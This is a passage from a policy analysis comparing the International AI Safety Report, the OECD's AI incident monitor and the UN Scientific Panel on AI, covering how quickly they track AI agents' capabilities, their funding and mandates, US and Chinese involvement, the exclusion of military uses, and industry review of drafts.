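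METR's tests are stronger evidence against the statement because agents attempt the tasks without a person guiding them. By November 2026, the best agent could complete some week-long tasks on its own. The entry was therefore out of date for well-specified software work, although test tasks are tidier than most projects and a 50% success rate is too low for many employers. Neither example shows that agents can independently run projects that depend on several people and incomplete information.

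Official expectations changed faster than the trend in the 2026 edition implied. Bengio and colleagues projected that agents would complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030, at an 80% success rate. Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that, at the current rate of improvement, agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The two projections aren't directly comparable because the Panel gave no success rate, but a policymaker would plan differently for "soon" than for 2030.

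Bengio and colleagues could have used their own figures to attach a rough review date to the entry. If a multi-day project means at least 16 hours of human work, agents with a two-hour horizon need about three more doublings. Counting from August 2025, they would reach 16 hours at a 50% success rate between July 2026 and the spring of 2027. At an 80% success rate, they would start from half an hour, need five doublings, and reach 16 hours between the spring of 2027 and the summer of 2028. These dates would be uncertain, but a reader in late 2026 would know from them to check the statement before relying on it. Few other statements in the edition need a review date so soon. For example, its explanation of why an agent with access to a power grid is more dangerous than one with access to a shopping basket will probably hold for years.

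### What the faster publications give up

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl present the Key Updates in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* as a way to give policymakers timely evidence while keeping the Report's high standards. The updates seem to have kept much of the Report's review process. Bengio (2025) credits the Expert Advisory Panel with technical feedback on the *Second Key Update* also.

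The main trade-off in the two updates was narrower coverage. Only the October update has a figure for agents' capabilities, so together they gave readers one new data point on agents. Both also came out before the cut-off for the 2026 edition, when a full assessment was only months away. They would have been more useful in the long gap after it.

The UN Panel's thematic brief gives up more breadth, since it covers one incident. The agents acted between May and July 2026, and in August commentators were arguing about OpenAI's account of the activity. The brief appeared on 21 September, which is quick for a body of 40 people, so the first company disclosures were at least three weeks old by then and the latest events were between seven and twelve weeks old.

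The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI saved some time by publishing its brief before editing was complete. Its press release also seems rushed, since one member's quotation contains almost the same sentence twice. The Panel plans to post revised versions of the brief at the same address and list the earlier ones below. This is a sensible compromise, because leaders at the General Assembly could read the brief that week and later readers can see what has changed. However, a government might quote the first version after the Panel has corrected it. The brief also does not update the Panel's July figures on capability or adoption.

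AIM is the fastest of the three, but it shortens only the second delay, so it could not have picked up the wiki case in May. If it dates such a case by its coverage, a chart of incidents would show what agents did in May as happening in September, and could suggest that their behaviour suddenly got worse in the autumn.

AIM is this fast because language models do the classification. It covers more than a brief on one incident does, but only harms and hazards reported in the news. The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. These would be more reliable than a first news story, because a court or regulator has examined the evidence, but they often come months or years after the event. A record that combined them with news reports would need to show which entries were still unconfirmed.

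Publishing the Report more often would help more than reviewing it faster. If the writers had halved the two months between cut-off and publication, the understatement in February would have fallen from a factor of 1.4 to 1.2, given a doubling time of four months. This gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the time horizons, and is a poor reason to drop a round of review.

An extra Key Update in August 2026, with the same two months for review and a cut-off at the start of June, would have helped much more. A reader in December would then have had evidence six months old instead of twelve, and the understatement would have fallen from a factor of 8 to 2.8, or from 3.3 to 1.8 at the slower rate. Such an update could consist of a few figures on task length and agent use, each with the date of the original measurement. These would be quicker to check than a full chapter and would cover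 the part of the Report that goes out of date fastest.

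## How far the assessments can stay politically neutral

An extra Key Update would need a government willing to provide staff and money, so even the timing of an assessment depends partly on politics. Governments and companies can also influence what an assessment covers, who works on it, who comments on the drafts and who approves the wording.

### Mandates, money and experts

The table compares the three assessments with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which many people cite as a model for AI.

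| | The Report | OECD | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Summit of governments in 2023 | Member governments | General Assembly resolution | Member governments |
| Staff and money | Secretariat from the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila | Permanent staff; contributions from members | UN staff; voluntary donations | Small secretariat; voluntary contributions from governments |
| Choice of experts | Governments nominate the advisory panel | OECD staff write, with expert groups | Open call; Secretary-General proposes; Assembly appoints | Governments and observer organisations nominate; an elected bureau selects |
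| Review | Specialists, advisers, companies, civil society | National delegations, business, civil society | Mostly internal so far | Experts and governments |
| Final wording | Writers and chair | Staff, usually with a committee's consent | Panel members | Governments approve the summary line by line |

The British government has the most practical influence over the Report. It commissioned the series, according to AAP's press release, and it owns the copyright. Bengio and colleagues list 14 people in the 2026 secretariat, of whom nine work for the UK's AI Security Institute and five for Mila. The AI Security Institute also tests AI models, so the writers may have to judge research by the organisation that runs their secretariat. Bengio writes in his foreword to the 2025 edition that the British government agreed to the writers' complete independence. Nothing suggests that it broke this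 promise, but it could end the series by withdrawing its staff, which gives the writers some reason not to embarrass it.

Governments choose people from universities, government and industry for the Report's advisory panel. The British government's list, *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members*, includes university professors and officials such as France's national coordinator for AI. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. The UN's 2025 nominee was Amandeep Singh Gill, head of the office that now coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat.

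Member governments have more formal control over the OECD. They fund it, largely through contributions based on the size of their economies, and a committee of their representatives typically has to declassify a paper on AI before the OECD can publish it. This lets members ask for changes, and outsiders can't see the earlier drafts.

No committee votes on the daily entries in the OECD's incident monitor, so governments can influence them only through the definitions and the method. The OECD uses OpenAI's language models to determine what counts as an incident, even when the incident involves OpenAI, which could introduce commercial bias. The OECD could check for this by having another company's model classify a sample of the same articles.

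Candidates for the UN Panel must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so after their appointment. The UN General Assembly resolution doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures. This matters because some members work for companies with a stake in AI. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists a research director at Meta and a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank. In June 2026 the European Union asked how the Panel manages such ties. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Ressa answered by describing continuing disclosures, confidentiality arrangements and limits on who can attend meetings or see documents.

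Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the Panel has still not shown how it secures its independence. They point out that the Panel names its donors but not how much each gave. Readers therefore can't tell whether one donor paid for most of the work. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) is much more favourable to the Panel, but notes that bodies meant to serve poorer countries still depend mainly on rich countries and a few foundations.

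The Panel also needs governments' continued goodwill, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them, even if its members promise not to take instructions. Bengio asked governments in June to help pay for more in-person meetings. The General Assembly may also reconsider the Panel's mandate at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, a few months after the next annual report is due.

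### What line-by-line approval would change

In the IPCC, scientists write the reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio rejected this model at the launch of the UN Panel's preliminary report in July. According to the United Nations transcript, he argued that mixing evidence with political preferences distorts the evidence, and gave the wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example. People who had seen that process advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart.

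Approval has advantages. A government that has accepted a sentence can't easily dismiss it later, whereas any government can ignore the Report or the UN Panel with little consequence. Delegates also read closely when a sentence affects their country. If they had read the 2026 edition's statements about agents that closely, one of them might well have asked for the figures behind "increasingly common across industries".

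But delegates would have had other motives too. A government that uses agents to process benefit claims might want a softer sentence about decisions agents make without supervision, and one whose companies sell agents might resist a sentence about the agents' failures. They would probably compromise on vaguer wording, and vagueness is already the main problem with the statements on agent use.

Speed is another obstacle. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years. If agents' time horizons kept doubling every seven months, those horizons would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. But most of the IPCC's time goes into writing and review, so governments could approve a short text on agents much faster.

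The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could review the UN Panel's report and add footnotes, making objections visible without changing the scientists' text. The final resolution includes no such council. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, during the negotiations developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the Panel, while richer countries firmly opposed any government influence.

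The Panel's search for consensus also affects its wording. Any member could have refused to sign off on the preliminary report, and the text would have recorded the disagreement. Bengio told the United Nations briefing that nobody refused, and that no single member could have blocked publication. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". In assessing agents, such a process tends to favour well-documented capabilities over early signs of change. Forty people can agree on a published time horizon more easily than on scattered reports that firms are supervising agents less, even if those reports would matter more to a regulator.

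### The United States and China

The two countries with the most AI development have different relationships with each of the three assessments.

| | The Report | OECD | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nominated an adviser in 2025 but not in 2026 | Member | Voted against the appointments |
| China | Nominated an adviser for both editions | Not a member | Voted for the appointments |

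The lists of nominating countries in the Report's two full editions differ only in that the 2026 list omits the United States. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed 30 countries, and the US nominee was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists the other 29. The change is easy to miss because the 2026 edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", and the UN, the EU and the OECD bring the total to 32.

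Bengio confirmed at the launch that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition, although it had commented on earlier drafts. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a reporter's request for comment, so it is unclear whether the US government objected to the content or was simply withdrawing from international commitments.

The United States' position on the UN Panel is clearer. The General Assembly created the Panel without a vote in August 2025, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on its 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial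 intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The US representative cited sovereignty and called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. Part of this objection seems misplaced, since the Panel can't regulate anything. The sovereignty concern is about who should govern AI, so the United States could hold it even if every statement in the Panel's reports were correct. Despite the vote, the Panel's members include Martha Palmer from the United States.

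The UN record includes no explanation of Paraguay's vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee because of his links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

China has supported both the Report and the Panel while pressing its own priorities. Two Chinese scientists sit on the Panel: Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Haitao Song, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai. In the General Assembly, China asked the Panel to treat capacity building (help for countries that lack skills and computing power) as a core issue. China is also setting up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July. No Western country joined. If the organisation starts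 publishing figures on agents, governments may have another set of definitions to reconcile.

Other governments also have preferences about what the Panel studies. In June, India asked it not to focus solely on risks, and the European Union suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, none of them specifically about agents. Britain came closest to asking for the missing data when it encouraged the Panel to study how AI is adopted, spreads and enters critical sectors.

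### What the American absence means for data on agents

American companies probably hold most of the records of how people use the leading agents. At the July launch, Ressa said that US institutions had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. She added that outsiders see only what developers choose to share about how their systems behave in the real world.

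An American seat on the Report's advisory panel would not have given the Report access to company records, because the nominees' role is to comment on drafts. American developers also stayed involved by reviewing the 2026 draft.

Without US support, the Report and the UN Panel lose a possible link to what the US government learns from developers. According to Tanner and colleagues, a US government centre for AI standards has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 also created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The process for choosing those models is classified, so the government might not share the results even if it supported the assessments. Access before release also comes too early to show how customers will use a model,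 so US agencies may know little about agent deployment themselves.

The greater harm is probably to future data. A duty to report agent use would achieve little unless it bound companies in the United States. The June order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and a government that considers the UN Panel an overreach is unlikely to collect data for it. There is still some contact, as US officials took part at working level in the UN's July meeting in Geneva.

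Companies can still report directly, as some already do under the OECD's Hiroshima framework. The OECD may be the best place to ask for usage totals, because the United States is a member. Those totals would leave out China, which is not a member, and none of the figures on agent use in the three assessments seems to come from a Chinese developer either. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe generally agreed that more data on real-world deployment are needed, but saw structural obstacles to collecting them.

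### The ban on recommendations

The OECD gives policy advice, but the Report and the UN Panel do not. Some governments wanted the Panel to give it. In June, Uruguay asked on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". Bengio replied that recommendations would quickly politicise the Panel. Ressa argued in July that the report is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it makes no recommendations.

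The ban on recommendations offers limited protection when other people add them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres introduced the preliminary report by telling governments "Do not wait," according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He then left the co-chairs to present the findings, out of respect for the Panel's independence. A government that distrusts the UN may not distinguish his message from theirs.

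It is also hard to describe a gap in the evidence without suggesting how to fill it. When a reporter asked at the launch what would improve the evidence, Bengio said this was asking for a recommendation, then argued for more research outside the leading companies. Ressa went further and spoke of giving official statisticians and independent evaluators access to AI systems in ways that protect privacy. This would be a sensible way to measure agent use, but it is hard to distinguish from a recommendation.

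According to Digital Watch, Bengio suggested at the India summit in February that scientists could address this by adding policy options and their likely consequences without choosing between them. For agents, they could compare a reporting duty for developers with a survey of firms, including what each would cost and which data it would miss. Governments could still accuse the writers of favouring certain options, but they would at least learn how to get the missing data.

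### Military agents

The UN Panel can't cover military AI, and the wording of this exclusion became stricter during the negotiations. An early draft of the UN General Assembly resolution mentioned the non-military domain only when it described an earlier agreement. The next draft stated that the resolution itself focused on non-military AI. The July 2025 draft extended the limit to the Panel's activities, and the final text kept that wording.

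Russia insisted on the limit again in June 2026, and Bengio confirmed that the preliminary report did not cover military applications, though it did discuss cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists. The Panel can therefore discuss a gang that uses an agent to find weaknesses in a hospital's software, but not an army that uses the same agent for the same purpose. The exclusion also covers more than weapons. An agent that orders spare parts for tanks serves a military purpose, even though a supermarket might use a similar one to restock its shelves.

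The UN General Assembly's separate resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* notes that states are increasingly integrating AI into military applications. But it does not cover civilian AI, so neither resolution provides for an assessment of both civilian and military uses.

This gap could distort a trend. Suppose civilian agents carry out 100 million tasks in one year and 150 million in the next, while military agents go from 20 million to 80 million. The civilian figures would show growth of 50%, but total use would have grown by 92%. The real military figures are unknown, but current US policy favours growth. Tanner and colleagues describe a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that promotes the adoption of AI for national security. It also orders the termination of contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their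 products.

Excluding military use probably made it easier for governments to agree on the Panel. For now, the exclusion may leave out less than it seems to, because the Panel summarises published research and armed forces publish little about their agents. The OECD's definition of an incident has no military exception, so its monitor can record a military case if journalists find out about it. The Panel could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by stating, next to any global figure on agents, that the figure excludes military use.

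### Bengio's several roles

Bengio chairs the Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and speaks publicly about the dangers of AI. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, he warned that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year. He also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI systems designed to explain and predict rather than act as agents. A critic could reasonably worry that he gives too much weight to evidence that agents are dangerous.

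The disclaimer that the Report need not represent his views is a weak reply, since he has final responsibility for the text. The mix of contributors is more reassuring. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. Geoffrey Hinton, another senior adviser, has warned that AI could threaten human survival. In the 2025 edition, the experts acknowledged that they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major". But they did not record who took which side, so readers can't tell how Kapoor would have worded the section on loss of control.

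The texts do not appear to have a consistent slant. Two of the errors in the 2026 edition, the outdated source on recent deployment and the misreading of time horizons, made agents look more widespread or more autonomous than the sources showed. But the edition's key developments use the lower of the two available figures for task length, and the October 2025 update reports how often agents failed at open-ended web tasks.

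Bengio's roles are a bigger problem if governments treat the two assessments as independent. Ressa told the General Assembly that the Panel had relied on the Report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. Mila, which helps run the Report, says several members of its community also contributed to the UN report. If both publications describe agents as spreading quickly, a government should treat their agreement as little more than one judgement. A different chair for one of them would help, but the Panel would also have to rely less on the Report.

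### Companies that review the drafts

Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition before publication. They included OpenAI, which was not on the 2025 list. The Chinese developer Zhipu was on the 2025 list but not the 2026 one. No major Chinese developer reviewed the 2026 edition, although a Chinese government nominee did. The United States had leading developers among the reviewers but no government nominee.

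A company that sells agents would like customers to read that agents are common, but would rather regulators did not read that people supervise them poorly. It could influence the assessment on both points without stating anything false, by pointing the writers to favourable studies.

The main safeguard is that the writers decide which comments to accept. Thirty civil society organisations also reviewed the 2026 draft and could object to a claim that flattered the industry, though they were not fully separate from it, since they included NASSCOM, India's software industry association. Excluding companies altogether would probably make the Report worse, because they can spot factual mistakes about their products that nobody else would notice.

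Publishing reviewers' comments together with the writers' responses would be a better remedy. The IPCC does this, but the Report does not appear to. Readers could then see whether a developer had asked for a change to a sentence about agents and how the writers responded. Companies might be less frank in public, so the writers could start by publishing only the comments that led them to change the text.
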